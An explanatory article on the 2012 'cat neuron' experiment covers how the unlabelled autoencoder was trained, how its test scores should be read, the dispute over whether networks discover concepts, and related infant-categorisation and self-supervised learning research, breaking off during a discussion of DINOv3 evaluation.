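# Do deep networks discover concepts such as "cat", or do human observers supply them?

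## What was the "cat neuron", and what is the dispute about?

The "cat neuron" is a single unit in an artificial neural network that a team from Google and Stanford University described in June 2012. The team trained the network on still frames from YouTube videos, without labels showing which frames contained cats. After training, the unit tended to output higher numbers for pictures of cat faces than for other pictures. The team presented this as a machine that had learned for itself what a cat looks like. Critics reply that the unit only outputs numbers, and that people who already knew what cats are looked for it and named it.

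Jeff Dean, a senior engineer at Google, and Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor then visiting the company, announced the result in a blog post, *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I* (2012). They wrote that the network had "discovered" what a cat looked like from unlabelled stills alone; the quotation marks around "discovered" are theirs. Google staff made bolder claims elsewhere. Dean told The New York Times that the system "basically invented the concept of a cat", and pieces such as Smithsonian Magazine's *With No Human Supervision, 16,000 Computers Learn to Recognize Cats* spread the remark. Peter Norvig, also of Google, told an audience at that year's Singularity Summit that the system, "without being told anything, has invented these concepts". The computer scientist J. Mark Bishop (2021) quotes the talk at length to attack it in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid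 and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*.

*Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2012) makes two different claims about its network. The abstract calls the network "sensitive to" cat faces, but the paper later says that it learns "the concepts of cat faces and human bodies". Anyone with the network and a set of pictures can check whether a unit responds more to cats. Whether that response means the network has the concept of a cat depends on what a concept is and on what else has to be true of the network.

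### Neurons, layers, training and labels

An artificial neuron is a small piece of arithmetic. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI ID a Cat?* (2025) defines it as a mathematical function with several inputs and one output. The neuron multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the products, adds one more number called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

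In the oldest version, which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published in 1943, the neuron outputs 1 (it "fires") if the sum is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. For example, a neuron might have two inputs, the brightness of two pixels, with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.5. If the brightnesses are 0.9 and 0.2, the sum is 1.8 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 1.1, and the neuron fires. If the two values are swapped, the sum is −1.0, and the neuron outputs 0.

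Most later neurons give a graded number instead of 0 or 1. This number is the neuron's activation, and "firing" means that it is high. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) uses the usual notation aᵢˡ(x) for the activation of neuron i in layer l for the image x. A neuron's activation depends on the image, so calling it a cat neuron is a claim about how its activations vary over a collection of images. The choice of collection can affect whether that claim holds.

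Engineers stack neurons in layers. The lowest layer takes in the pixels, and each layer's outputs become the next layer's inputs. A greyscale picture of 50 by 50 pixels enters as 2,500 numbers, or equivalently as a single point in a space of 2,500 dimensions. According to Quanta Magazine, photographs of cats fill a complicated region of that space, and a network that recognises cats has found the region's boundary.

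The network finds the boundary through training. Its weights start random, and an algorithm adjusts them a little at a time to reduce some measure of error. In the standard method, the algorithm measures error by comparing the network's answers with labels, which are category names that people have attached to the examples. Dean and Ng explain that to build a system that tells cars from motorcycles, engineers first need tens of thousands of pictures that someone has already marked "car" or "motorcycle".

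The 2012 network was trained without labels. It was an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input after passing it through an internal code. Its error was mainly the difference between the original picture and the reproduction, which is calculated without any category names.

### Two neurons that both go by the name "cat"

The cat neuron is different from the output neuron for "cat" in an image classifier. In a classifier, people choose the categories before training and assign each one its own output neuron in the last layer. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) describes the general case, with M categories and M output cells, where the cell with the largest output determines the network's answer. Which cell stands for cats is arbitrary. If the engineers put "cat" third on their list, training raises the third output for pictures with that label and lowers it for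 the rest. If they had put it seventh, the seventh neuron would have learned to respond to cats instead.

Even in a classifier, people make this assignment only for the last layer. Antikythera's *Learning* describes an output neuron for bananas that takes its inputs from a layer of 128 others. None of the 128 is a banana neuron, or the output layer would be superfluous. But the earlier layers must already have done most of the processing needed to recognise a banana, since the output neuron only forms a weighted average of its inputs. So the engineers decide where the answer appears and which answers count as correct, but not how the lower layers produce it.

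Nobody had assigned the 2012 neuron to anything. It was a top-layer neuron, one of many in the highest layer of a network that had trained without labels. Once training was over, Le and colleagues put together a test set of cat faces and other pictures, checked how well each neuron's activation separated the two groups, and reported the best one. The labels came in at that stage, when they could no longer alter the network's weights. (In a separate experiment the team did add output neurons and train with labels, to sort photographs into thousands of categories. The cat neuron did not come from there.)

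Ng described the search in a radio interview, transcribed in Public Radio East's *A Massive Google Network Learns To Identify — Cats* (2012). The team asked what appears a lot on YouTube, "we thought cats", and looked for a neuron to match. Ng was sure that the network had learned plenty of other things: "cats was one thing we happen to look for and found". Both sides of the dispute can cite this interview, since it confirms that no one steered the training towards cats and that the team came up with the idea of looking for one.

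In a classifier, people choose the name first and training makes a neuron fit it, whereas in 2012 people found a name for a neuron that training had already produced.

### Category and concept, extension and meaning

Part of the dispute comes from the word "concept", which ordinarily means more than a category. A category, in the minimal sense, is a group of inputs that a system treats alike, so even a coin-sorting machine has categories. Someone who has the concept of a cat can sort cats from dogs, and also knows that cats are animals, that kittens grow into cats, and that a statue of a cat doesn't need food.

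Philosophers draw a related distinction between a concept's extension and its meaning. The extension of "cat" is everything the word applies to, including cats that nobody ever photographed. The meaning is harder to define. The philosopher Tim Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, ties it to inferences, such as that a cat is an animal and usually has four legs, a head and fur. Räz deliberately sets a low standard for having a concept, which requires certain abilities but not consciousness or a mind. On this account, a network demonstrates that it has captured an extension through its patterns of activation, and it has something of the meaning if it also encodes some of those inferences.

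The distinction matters because a test with pictures gives direct evidence only about extension, and only about a small part of it. If one neuron responds to cats and another responds to two pointed triangles above two round spots, the two might respond identically to a set of front-facing cat portraits. Räz makes the same point about aeroplanes: where a person sees a plane, a network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Distinguishing the two cat-portrait neurons would require pictures that contain a cat without the shapes or the shapes without a cat, such as a cat from behind or a cat mask on a wall. The 2012 test used cat faces, so "cat-face neuron" would have been the more careful name.

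Researchers who study the insides of networks often use "concept" in a much less demanding sense. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, defines a concept roughly as a unit of information that stays recognisable across contexts, whether or not people have a word for it. By that standard, a network could have thousands of concepts that no human shares. "Representation" also has two uses. Engineers apply it to almost any internal encoding, while philosophers have long distinguished genuine representation from mere correlation, as *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out. "The network learned the concept of a cat" can therefore be a modest technical claim or a startling one, depending on who is speaking.

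### The grandmother neuron

Le and colleagues took inspiration from an old conjecture that the brain contains "grandmother neurons", cells that each respond to one particular person or kind of thing, such as one's grandmother. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* traces the idea to the neuroscientists Jerome Lettvin and Jerzy Konorski in the 1960s. Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues revived interest in the idea in 2005, when they published recordings from epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains. According to *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, one neuron responded to seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to none of 80 pictures of other people, animals and places. The cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. *The Value of Failure in Science* notes that Quian Quiroga does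 not regard such cells as grandmother neurons in the original sense.

The Google team wanted to know whether that kind of specificity could arise from unlabelled pictures. If it could, a baby might in principle learn to group faces together just by seeing many of them, without a teacher or a reward.

### The two claims

The case for discovery is that the network learned to detect cat faces even though its training frames, taken from random videos, had no labels and it was not rewarded for telling cats from anything else. After training, one neuron separated cat faces from other pictures much better than any neuron in the same network had before. When the team computed the picture that would excite this neuron most, the result looked, in Norvig's words, "like a cat pretty much". On this view, the grouping existed before anyone named it, and neither looking for it nor naming it created it.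 The researchers did go looking for cats, but the search could have failed, and Ng admitted to being a little surprised that it succeeded.

The opposing view is that nothing in the network was about cats until a person treated it that way. In *Human and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher and psychiatrist Thomas Fuchs (2022) argues that a network recognises nothing, because recognition involves an experience of familiarity that the network lacks. He compares it to a clock, which people use to tell the time but which does not know the time itself. The network's programs likewise serve a purpose "only for us". Fuchs mentions a system that identified cows in all sorts of positions but then mistook a cow at the seashore for a ship; in his view, it had never recognised a cow.

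This argument can be made without appealing to consciousness. The same string of bits can be decoded as a JPEG picture or an MP3 recording, and nothing in the string determines which. Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, treats this ambiguity as normal for letters, words and files, then asks whether neural networks can escape it. If they cannot, an activation of 0.9 does not mean "cat" until someone specifies how to interpret it. Norvig spoke of tens of thousands of nodes, each matching a different subset of the images, and a person with the concept of a cat picked out one of them.

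Other critics make narrower objections. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) grants that some units become active when certain concepts are present. But it lists the belief that networks "accidentally learn human concepts" among the field's misconceptions, partly because such units do not play the causal role that the concept plays for people. Bishop concludes that the 2012 work did not prove that grandmother cells exist or that networks understand pictures in any human-like way. The first point is a little unfair to Le and colleagues, who offered the grandmother neuron only as an inspiration and a possibility.

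The two camps could agree on every measurement from 2012 and still disagree, because they are arguing about several things at once. Some of these are matters for experiment:

- How well did the neuron tell cat faces from other pictures, and compared with what?
- Can groupings like this form without labels as a rule, and how much do people put in beforehand through the choice of images and the design of the network?
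- How do researchers decide what to call a neuron, and how often is the name wrong?
- Does the network keep "cat" in one neuron, and does it do anything with the signal?
- Do the network's cats and ours remain the same set once the pictures become unusual?

Even if the answer to all of these is yes, there is still a philosophical question about what makes an activation mean "cat" rather than merely correlate with cats, and whether an observer has to be part of the answer. Lässig's work raises a question between the experimental and philosophical ones, which is whether someone who had only the network, with its labels removed and its neurons shuffled, could work out what each neuron stands for.

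## What did the 2012 experiment do and measure?

All the accuracy figures for the cat neuron come from the labelled test pictures, not the YouTube frames the network trained on.

### The training images and the network

Le and colleagues took only one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos, to avoid near-duplicates. Each frame was a colour image of 200 by 200 pixels. To estimate how common faces were, the team ran an off-the-shelf face detector on 100,000 small patches cut at random from the frames, and it flagged fewer than 3%. They give no such figure for cats, and say only that body parts and pets were the most common objects.

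The network consisted of three identical stages, one on top of another. Each stage had three layers, which did different jobs.

Each neuron in the first filtering layer computed a weighted sum of the pixels in an 18-by-18 square. The sum is high when the square resembles the pattern of the neuron's weights, which might be an edge at a particular angle. Training changed only the weights of the filtering layers.

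Each pooling neuron squared the filter outputs in a 5 by 5 neighbourhood, added them up and took the square root of the sum. The slides of Le's 2012 talk, *Tera-scale deep learning*, give a small example. Suppose two filters detect the same edge at neighbouring places. If the edge is at the first place, the filters output 1 and 0, and the pooled value is √(1² + 0²) = 1. If the edge moves to the second place, they output 0 and 1, and the pooled value is still 1. The next stage therefore receives the same number wherever the edge lies within the pool.

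The **contrast normalisation** layer subtracted from each output a weighted average of the outputs around it, then divided the result by a measure of how active that neighbourhood was. The final value measured how far a neuron stood out from its neighbours.

The network learned separate weights for every location in the picture, whereas many image networks apply the same filters everywhere. Each neuron connected only to a small region of the layer below, so a top-layer neuron covered a fixed area of the image. The team resized the test pictures to fit that area.

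The network had about a billion adjustable weights. Le and colleagues write that training took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores, although they give a week in their conference slides.

### What training minimised

Training searched for the weights that made this quantity as small as possible:

Σᵢ ( ‖W₂W₁ᵀx⁽ⁱ⁾ − x⁽ⁱ⁾‖² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀx⁽ⁱ⁾)²) )

- x⁽ⁱ⁾ is the i-th training example, written as a list of numbers. For the first stage these are pixel values, and for the later stages they are the outputs of the stage below.
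- W₁ holds the encoding weights, so W₁ᵀx⁽ⁱ⁾ is the list of filter outputs for that example.
- W₂ holds the decoding weights, which turn the filter outputs back into an estimate of x⁽ⁱ⁾.
- Hⱼ holds the weights of the j-th pooling neuron. They are all equal and stay fixed throughout training.
- ε is a small constant that keeps the square root well behaved near zero.
- λ, which the team set to 0.1, controls how much the second term counts relative to the first.

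The first term, the reconstruction error, is the squared difference between the example and the network's copy of it. It is small when the filter outputs retain enough information to rebuild the example.

The second term adds up the pooled outputs, so it is small when few pooling neurons are active for any one picture. If two filters each output 1 for the same picture, they add √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41 to the sum when they belong to the same pool (ignoring ε), but 1 + 1 = 2 when they belong to different pools. Training therefore favours pools whose filters tend to respond to the same pictures. Le and colleagues rely on this to keep the pooled outputs stable when an object shifts or changes shape a little.

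The team summed this quantity over the three stages and trained all of them together. People chose the formula, and it favours some kinds of grouping over others, but no symbol in it stands for a cat or any other category. It treats a frame with a cat in it the same way as a frame with a car.

In a blog post the week the paper came out, Educating Silicon's *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google*, a Google employee suggested why such training would produce a neuron for cat faces. The post describes the network's face feature as emerging because it is a compact way to reconstruct the inputs. Cat ears, eyes and muzzles tend to appear together, in much the same arrangement. A single neuron that is active when the whole arrangement is present can help rebuild all the parts, and it adds less to the second term than many separate active neurons would. The explanation is plausible, but Le and colleagues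 did not test it directly.

### How the team found the neuron

Dean and Ng wrote that they hypothesised the network would learn to recognise common objects in the videos. The team looked for a face neuron first, and looked for human-body and cat neurons only after finding it.

For cats, they built a test set of 28,409 pictures. The 10,000 cat faces came from a collection that other researchers had published in 2008 for work on detecting cat heads. The other 18,409 pictures came at random from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The search then went as follows:

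1. Run every test picture through the trained network and record each neuron's activations.
2. For each neuron, find its highest and lowest activation and place 20 equally spaced thresholds between them.
3. At each threshold, count every picture above it as a cat and every picture below it as something else, and work out the percentage that this gets right.
4. Keep each neuron's best threshold, then report the neuron with the highest percentage.

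Human labels therefore picked out the neuron, set its threshold and supplied its score, all after training had ended.

Labels could also have influenced the network's design if the team had tried many designs and kept the one with the best cat neuron. Le and colleagues say they chose the main settings to suit their computing budget. They did vary the filter size and the number of filter sets, but the accuracy of the best face neuron changed only slightly.

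### The scores

| Detector | Cat faces | Human faces |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best neuron in the untrained network | 66.0% | 67.0% |
| Best neuron in the first layer after training | 67.1% | 71.0% |
| Best linear filter | 67.8% (67.2% elsewhere in the paper) | 74.0% |
| Ordinary deep autoencoder, 3 layers | 67.5% | 72.3% |
| Ordinary deep autoencoder, 6 layers | 68.3% | 70.9% |
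| K-means | 68.5% | 72.5% |
| Best neuron without contrast normalisation | 69.3% | 78.5% |
| Best neuron in the full trained network | 74.8% (74.6% elsewhere in the paper) | 81.7% |

The baseline accuracy is 64.8%, not 50%, because about 65% of the test pictures are not cats, and a detector that never reports a cat is right about all of them. Almost any neuron can match this baseline if its threshold is set near the top of its range.

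The "best linear filter" is a piece of a training image, used as a template. The team cut out 100,000 pieces at random, measured how closely each one matched every test picture, and reported the piece that best separated the two groups. K-means sorts pictures into a fixed number of clusters, here 30,000. Le and colleagues tuned the K-means and autoencoder baselines to perform as well as possible, and gave them the same 1,000 machines for three days.

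The cat neuron classified about 21,250 of the 28,409 pictures correctly, about 2,840 more than the 18,409 that always answering "no" would get right. The best neuron in the untrained network improved on that baseline by only about 340. Training clearly made a difference, but the trained neuron still got about a quarter of the pictures wrong.

The team chose the neuron and scored it on the same pictures, which inflates the score slightly because the best of many neurons is partly the luckiest. With this many pictures, chance typically shifts a neuron's accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point, so even the luckiest of 100,000 equally good neurons would gain only about one point. The same search on the untrained network produced a score of 66.0%, so luck doesn't explain the trained network's 74.8%.

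The make-up of the test set is a more serious concern. All the cat faces came from one collection and nearly everything else from another, so the two groups could also differ in framing or background. If the cat pictures were more often close-ups on plain backgrounds, a neuron sensitive to those features would gain some accuracy without detecting cats. The linear filters could have benefited from the same differences but reached only about 68%, which suggests that simple differences of this kind don't raise accuracy very much. The human-body test avoids the problem because its positive and negative pictures came from a single benchmark, and the best neuron there scored about 77%. The cat test also wasn't designed to show whether the neuron can tell cats from dogs or foxes, since the other pictures could be of anything.

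### What 74.8% means when cats are rare

Accuracy on this test set is a poor guide to how often the neuron is right when it fires. The following figures are illustrative because Le and colleagues plot the neuron's activations but do not state what share of the cats it detected.

Suppose the neuron fired for 60% of the cat faces, or 6,000 of the 10,000. For an overall accuracy of 74.8%, it must have stayed below the threshold for about 15,250 of the non-cat pictures. It would have fired wrongly for the other 3,159, or about 17% of the non-cat pictures. About 65% of its 9,159 firings would then have been for cats.

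If only one picture in a hundred showed a cat face, only about 3% of the same neuron's firings at the same threshold would be for cats. Among 10,000 pictures, it would fire for 60 of the 100 with cat faces and for about 17% of the other 9,900, or roughly 1,700.

| Illustration | Test set (35% cats) | Collection with 1% cats |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cats that make the neuron fire | 60% | 60% |
| Share of other pictures that make it fire | 17% | 17% |
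| Share of firings that are for cats | 65% | 3% |

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the neuron fired for 60% of the cats. If it fired for only 30%, the same accuracy would imply false alarms on fewer than 1% of the other pictures, and about a quarter of its firings in the second collection would be for cats. Raising the threshold generally reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more cats.

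The neuron is still selective. In the first version of the example, a cat face is about three and a half times as likely as another picture to make it fire. But someone who watched the neuron over a day of ordinary video, without knowing its name, would mostly see it fire for things that are not cats. The measurement supports saying that the neuron responds more to cat faces than to other pictures, but not that it fires when there is a cat.

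### The face neuron and the missing cat control

Le and colleagues tested their face neuron much more thoroughly than the cat neuron. They shifted and rescaled ten pictures of faces and recorded how the neuron's average activation changed. They did the same with sequences of ten heads turning by up to 90 degrees. They concluded that the neuron was robust to these changes, including head turns, which are difficult to design for by hand. In the paper's conclusion, they say that the face, body and cat detectors all have this robustness, but the paper describes these tests only for faces.

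The most informative control was also only for faces. The team ran a face detector over the training images, removed every image in which it found a face, and trained the network again. The accuracy of the best face neuron fell from 81.7% to 72.5%, slightly below the best linear filter. This is good evidence that the face neuron owed its selectivity to the faces in the training frames, and that the design of the network and the search through its neurons were not enough to produce it. (Taking out the images with faces also takes out most of what usually appears around faces, such as shoulders and hair, so the control does not show that the faces alone were responsible.)

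The paper reports no such control for cats. A network trained without cats would probably have had a worse cat neuron, since the two neurons came from the same training. But other furry animals might have been enough to produce a fairly good one. If the best neuron had still scored, say, 73% after the team removed every cat from the training data, it would have been wrong to say that the network learned what a cat looks like from seeing cats.

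### Two ways of picturing what the neuron responds to

Le and colleagues used two methods to check what their neurons were responding to. The simpler one sorts the test pictures by how strongly they activated the neuron and displays the highest. For the face neuron they showed the top 48. These are real pictures and easy to recognise, but the method can only display what is in the test set, and more than a third of the cat test set was cat faces. Some other pattern might excite the cat neuron more than any cat does, and the method would not reveal it if no test picture contained it. Showing only the top few dozen pictures also leaves out the thousands ranked lower, where most of the mistakes are.

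The other method computes a picture instead of looking for one:

x* = the x that maximises f(x; W, H), subject to ‖x‖₂ = 1

Here x is a picture, f is the neuron's activation, and W and H are the network's weights, which no longer change. The algorithm computes how a small change in each pixel would affect the activation, adjusts the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats. The condition ‖x‖₂ = 1 fixes the overall magnitude of the pixel values, so the algorithm can't raise the activation just by increasing the contrast.

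For the cat neuron, the calculation produced the blurry cat face that circulated widely in 2012. This image is better evidence than the top test pictures in one respect, because the calculation uses no labels or photographs. Researchers had used labels to select the neuron, but the labels could not make its computed picture look like a cat. A neuron unrelated to cats that happened to score well on the test set could have produced a meaningless texture.

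The method has limits too. As Le and colleagues acknowledge, the algorithm can stop at a picture that produces a higher activation than any similar picture, but not the highest possible. The method also gives only one picture, which does not show how much an input can differ from it before the activation drops, or whether something quite different would also produce a high activation. A person still has to look at the picture and recognise a cat. Later methods of naming neurons have to deal with the same problems.

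### How much the unlabelled training helped with labelled categories

In their separate experiment with output neurons, Le and colleagues tested whether the unlabelled training helped with ordinary classification. They first trained the network without labels on YouTube and ImageNet pictures, then continued training with ImageNet's labels. The network classified 15.8% of pictures correctly across about 20,000 categories. The previous best was 9.3%, so Google's announcement reported a "70 percent relative improvement".

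Unlabelled training contributed only 2.2 of the 6.5 percentage points of that improvement. The same network reached 13.6% when it started from random weights and was trained only with labels. Unlabelled training mattered more with about 10,000 categories, where the network scored 19.2% with it and 16.1% without it, against a previous best of 16.7%. As Educating Silicon pointed out at the time, the system still failed about 85% of the time on the larger task, although the test was very hard.

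This is useful evidence that training without labels prepares a network to learn categories that people care about. But it concerns the highest layer as a whole, so it doesn't show whether the cat neuron contributed a great deal or almost nothing to the network's answers about cats.

### Early replications

Two follow-up studies came from Ng's group at Stanford, so neither was fully independent of the original. In *Emergence of Object-Selective Features in Unsupervised Feature Learning* (2012), Coates, Karpathy and Ng tried a much simpler method on 57 million small greyscale patches from YouTube thumbnails. They used K-means clustering to learn the filters and a second clustering step to pool similar ones, then repeated both steps on the results. This took three days on 30 machines.

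They looked only for faces, and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines, across all possible thresholds, the share of a neuron's firings that are for faces and the share of faces that make it fire. The best feature scored 86%. A linear classifier trained with labels directly on the pixels scored 77%, and K-means applied to whole patches in a single step scored 64%. Clustering could produce a good face detector, but only in several layers with pooling between them, which helps to explain why K-means did so badly as a baseline in the original paper.

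The patches in this study came from random positions and sizes, and the researchers estimate that well under 0.1% of them contained a well-framed face. Face-selective features still formed. This counters the possible objection that the network may have been helped by framing, since people who film cats and faces tend to put them in the middle of the picture. The researchers used labels only to probe the result "post hoc", as Le and colleagues had.

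Coates, Huval and colleagues came closer to repeating the original experiment in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (2013), and they did look for cats. They used nearly the same network design and training objective on 10 million YouTube thumbnails. They trained one network with 1.8 billion weights on three machines with graphics processors, and another with 11 billion weights on 16 machines.

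| Best neuron for | Untrained network | 1.8 billion weights | 11 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human faces | 64.8% | 88.2% | 86.5% |
| Upper bodies | 64.8% | 80.2% | 74.5% |
| Cats | 64.8% | 73.0% | 69.4% |

Always answering "no" scored 64.7% here, so the untrained network was practically useless. The smaller trained network came within two points of the original cat result, so the cat neuron is unlikely to have been an accident of one training run. Surprisingly, the larger network's best neurons were less selective for all three categories. Coates and colleagues improved its scores only slightly with further tuning, and thought that networks of this size might need new algorithms or new methods of analysis. The larger network may have encoded just as much about cats but spread the information over more neurons, which the test would miss because it measures one neuron at a time.

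### What replaced the method

The approach did not last long in this form. By 2013, Coates and colleagues listed large networks trained with labels among the top performers in visual recognition. Work on unlabelled video continued with other designs and objectives. *Object-Centric Representation Learning from Unlabeled Videos* (2016) describes a network trained on a million pairs of image regions, and displays the pictures that most strongly activated six of its neurons. Each neuron seems to match one meaningful category, but this is a judgement by eye about six examples, which is weaker evidence than a score on a test set. In a separate test of whether similar pictures had similar activations, the trained network retrieved matching pictures 32% of the time, compared with 17% for a network with random weights.

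In a Stanford talk transcribed in *Stanford AI Club* (2025), Dean returned to the cat neuron and still held that the network had come up with the concept of a cat from exposure alone. He then discussed language models, which also train without category labels. They predict missing or upcoming words, and the text itself contains the right answers. Researchers have since improved image networks well beyond the 2012 results by similarly training them on tasks whose answers come from the images themselves.

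## Can a network form a category of cats without labels?

A network can form a category of cats without labels, in the minimal sense of "category", as long as cats resemble one another more than they resemble other things. The suggested explanation for the 2012 cat neuron is that coding for a cat's features together is a compact way to reconstruct a picture. This applies to any network that has to encode pictures compactly. Training a network to predict missing parts of a picture similarly favors learning which features occur together, because the network can then predict the hidden ones from the visible ones.

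### How similar animals get similar codes

A few real measurements are enough to illustrate this. Mareschal, Quinn and French (2000), in *A Connectionist Account of Asymmetric Category Learning in Early Infancy*, list ten measurements from photographs of 18 cats and 18 dogs. These are the noses of four of the animals, in millimetres on the page:

| Animal | Nose length | Nose width | Difference | Sum |
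|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Cat 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Dog 13 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 19 |
| Dog 14 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 18 |

Suppose an autoencoder must pass both measurements through a single internal number. If that number is the difference between them, the two cats and dog 13 all get the code 1, so the network has to output the same nose measurements for all three. Their average, about 5.7 by 4.7 mm, minimizes the squared error, which still totals about 57.

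If the internal number is the sum, the network can recover the length as (sum + 1)/2 and the width as (sum − 1)/2. These formulas are exact for three of the animals. For dog 14, each is off by half a millimetre, giving a total squared error of 0.5. Training that reduces the error will therefore favour the sum over the difference. The sum is 5 and 7 for the cats and 18 and 19 for the dogs. The calculation does not use the names in the first column.

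These four animals are clear cases. Across all 36 animals, the sums run from 3 to 11 for the cats and from 6 to 28 for the dogs. A line between 11 and 12 would put every cat on one side and 15 of the 18 dogs on the other, but the sums have no gap there, and someone who had only the sums would have no reason to choose that line. Compression can place similar animals near each other without marking where one category ends and the next begins. More measurements may or may not produce a gap.

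### Infants who saw cats and infants who saw dogs

The photographs come from a study of infants aged three and four months. Quinn, Eimas and Rosenkrantz (1993), in *Evidence for representations of perceptually similar natural categories*, relied on the fact that infants tend to look longer at unfamiliar things. Twelve infants saw six pairs of cat photographs and twelve saw six pairs of dog photographs, for 15 seconds a pair. All of them then saw a new cat beside a new dog in two ten-second trials.

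The infants who had seen cats spent 65.1% of their looking time on the dog, so the new cat was apparently familiar to them and the dog was not. Those who had seen dogs split their time almost evenly, with 50.2% on the cat. They had still formed some category, because in another experiment infants who had seen dogs looked more at a bird than at a new dog (61.7%). Their category of dogs seems to have included cats.

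Quinn and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Infants who had seen no pictures beforehand did not prefer dogs to cats, and infants could tell individual cats apart and individual dogs apart. The evidence for the asymmetry was weaker, because the difference between the two groups of twelve was not statistically significant.

Mareschal and French proposed an explanation in *A Connectionist Account of Interference Effects in Early Infant Memory and Categorization* (1997), and the 2000 paper developed it. They trained small autoencoders to reproduce the measurements of the photographs. Each network had ten inputs, eight neurons in the middle and ten outputs, so it had to compress ten measurements into eight numbers. They trained it on twelve animals of one kind, two at a time, as the infants had seen them. The researchers then measured how badly it reproduced the measurements of new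 animals. They treated this error as the counterpart of looking time, on the theory that an infant keeps looking at a picture until it has built an accurate internal record of it.

The networks showed the same asymmetry. In a version where Mareschal and colleagues trained every network to the same standard of accuracy, the average errors over 50 networks were:

| Training animals | Error on a new cat | Error on a new dog |
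|---|---|---|
| Cats | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| Dogs | 0.41 | 0.35 |

The explanation is that the dogs' measurements vary more than the cats'. On a scale from 0 to 1, the dogs' noses had an average width of 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.20, while the cats' averaged 0.24 with a standard deviation of 0.07. The range within two standard deviations of the average is 0.13 to 0.93 for dogs, which includes nearly every cat, and 0.10 to 0.38 for cats, which excludes most dogs. On all ten measurements together, 9 of the 18 cats fell within the dogs' ranges, but only 2 of the 18 dogs fell within the cats'. A network trained on dogs has therefore already processed values like a cat's, but a network trained on cats hasn't processed values like those of most dogs.

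Besides accounting for the results from one set of photographs, the model made predictions that were tested with infants. It predicted that the asymmetry would survive if the infants saw a mixture of cats and dogs. Mareschal and colleagues showed 48 infants either eight cats and four dogs or eight dogs and four cats. The first group then spent 58.3% of their time on the new dog, and the second group spent 47.7% on the new cat, which was no different from chance. This time the difference between the groups was significant. The model also predicted that learning about dogs after cats would disrupt the category of cats more than the reverse. *Asymmetric interference in 3- to 4-month-olds' sequential category learning* (Mareschal, Quinn and French, 2002) confirmed this with infants.

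The boldest prediction was that different pictures of cats and dogs could reverse the asymmetry. French, Mareschal and colleagues tested this in *The Role of Bottom-Up Processing in Perceptual Categorization* (2004). They picked dog breeds that looked alike and cat breeds that looked very different, and slightly altered eight pictures of each. In the original set, the dogs' measurements varied 1.63 times as much as the cats'. In the new set, the cats' measurements varied 3.12 times as much as the dogs', and the cats' ranges contained the dogs'. The researchers also made a third set in which neither animal's ranges contained the other's.

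| Picture set | After seeing cats, time spent on the new dog | After seeing dogs, time spent on the new cat |
|---|---|---|
| Original: cats fall within the range of dogs | 65.1% | 50.2% |
| Reversed: dogs fall within the range of cats | 56.1% (no different from chance) | 72.7% |
| Neither falls within the other | 61.3% | 63.0% |

The infants behaved as the networks had. With the third set they formed two exclusive categories, even though the dogs still varied more than the cats, so variety alone does not explain the asymmetry. Adults had no trouble with the new pictures: nine out of ten sorted all 36 of the reversed set correctly, and the tenth made one mistake. It is hard to see how the infants could have reversed their behaviour if they had been relying on a category of cats that they had brought with them. (French and colleagues allow that the infants may have had such knowledge and failed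 to use it.)

The results are good evidence that a category can form from the statistics of what an infant or a network receives. They are a weaker model of the 2012 experiment, because the experimenters had already sorted the pictures, so most of the networks received only one kind of animal and never had to separate two. The mixed condition comes closer, but the networks that received mostly dogs formed one category for both animals. People had also chosen which ten features to measure. Infants may use others, since *Perceptual categorization of cat and dog silhouettes by 3- to 4-month-old infants* (2001) found that they could form separate categories from outlines alone.

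The category showed up as a lower reconstruction error for some animals than for others, and none of the networks had a cat neuron. French and colleagues measured distances between whole patterns of activation across the networks' eight middle neurons. After the networks were trained on dogs in the reversed set, a new dog's pattern tended to be closer to a familiar dog's pattern than a new cat's was.

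The reversal also makes it awkward to say that the infants had discovered "cat", because the category they formed from cats included or excluded dogs depending on the photographs.

### What current networks group together

Networks now train without labels on far more pictures, and nobody has to measure features such as noses first. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues built one of the best known, DINOv3, at Meta (*DINOv3*, 2025). It has 6.7 billion weights. The network cuts a picture into square patches and produces a list of activations for each patch and another for the whole picture.

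The network is trained on two tasks, neither of which uses category names. In the first, it receives ten crops of the same picture, two large and eight small, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make its outputs for them agree. The target outputs come from a slowly changing copy of the network. One crop may contain a cat's ear and another its tail. These crops share hardly any pixels, so a good way to make the outputs agree is to encode the kind of thing that both parts belong to. In the second task, the algorithm hides some patches of the picture and trains the network to predict their internal codes from the rest.

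Researchers commonly test whether a network groups pictures as people do by looking at nearest neighbours. *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) describes a typical version, in which researchers compare the network's activations for a test picture with those for every picture in ImageNet's labelled training set. They then classify the test picture using the labels of the ten most similar pictures. *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) uses a variant that gives more weight to the labels of closer neighbours. If most of the weight falls on "tabby", the test picture counts as a tabby.

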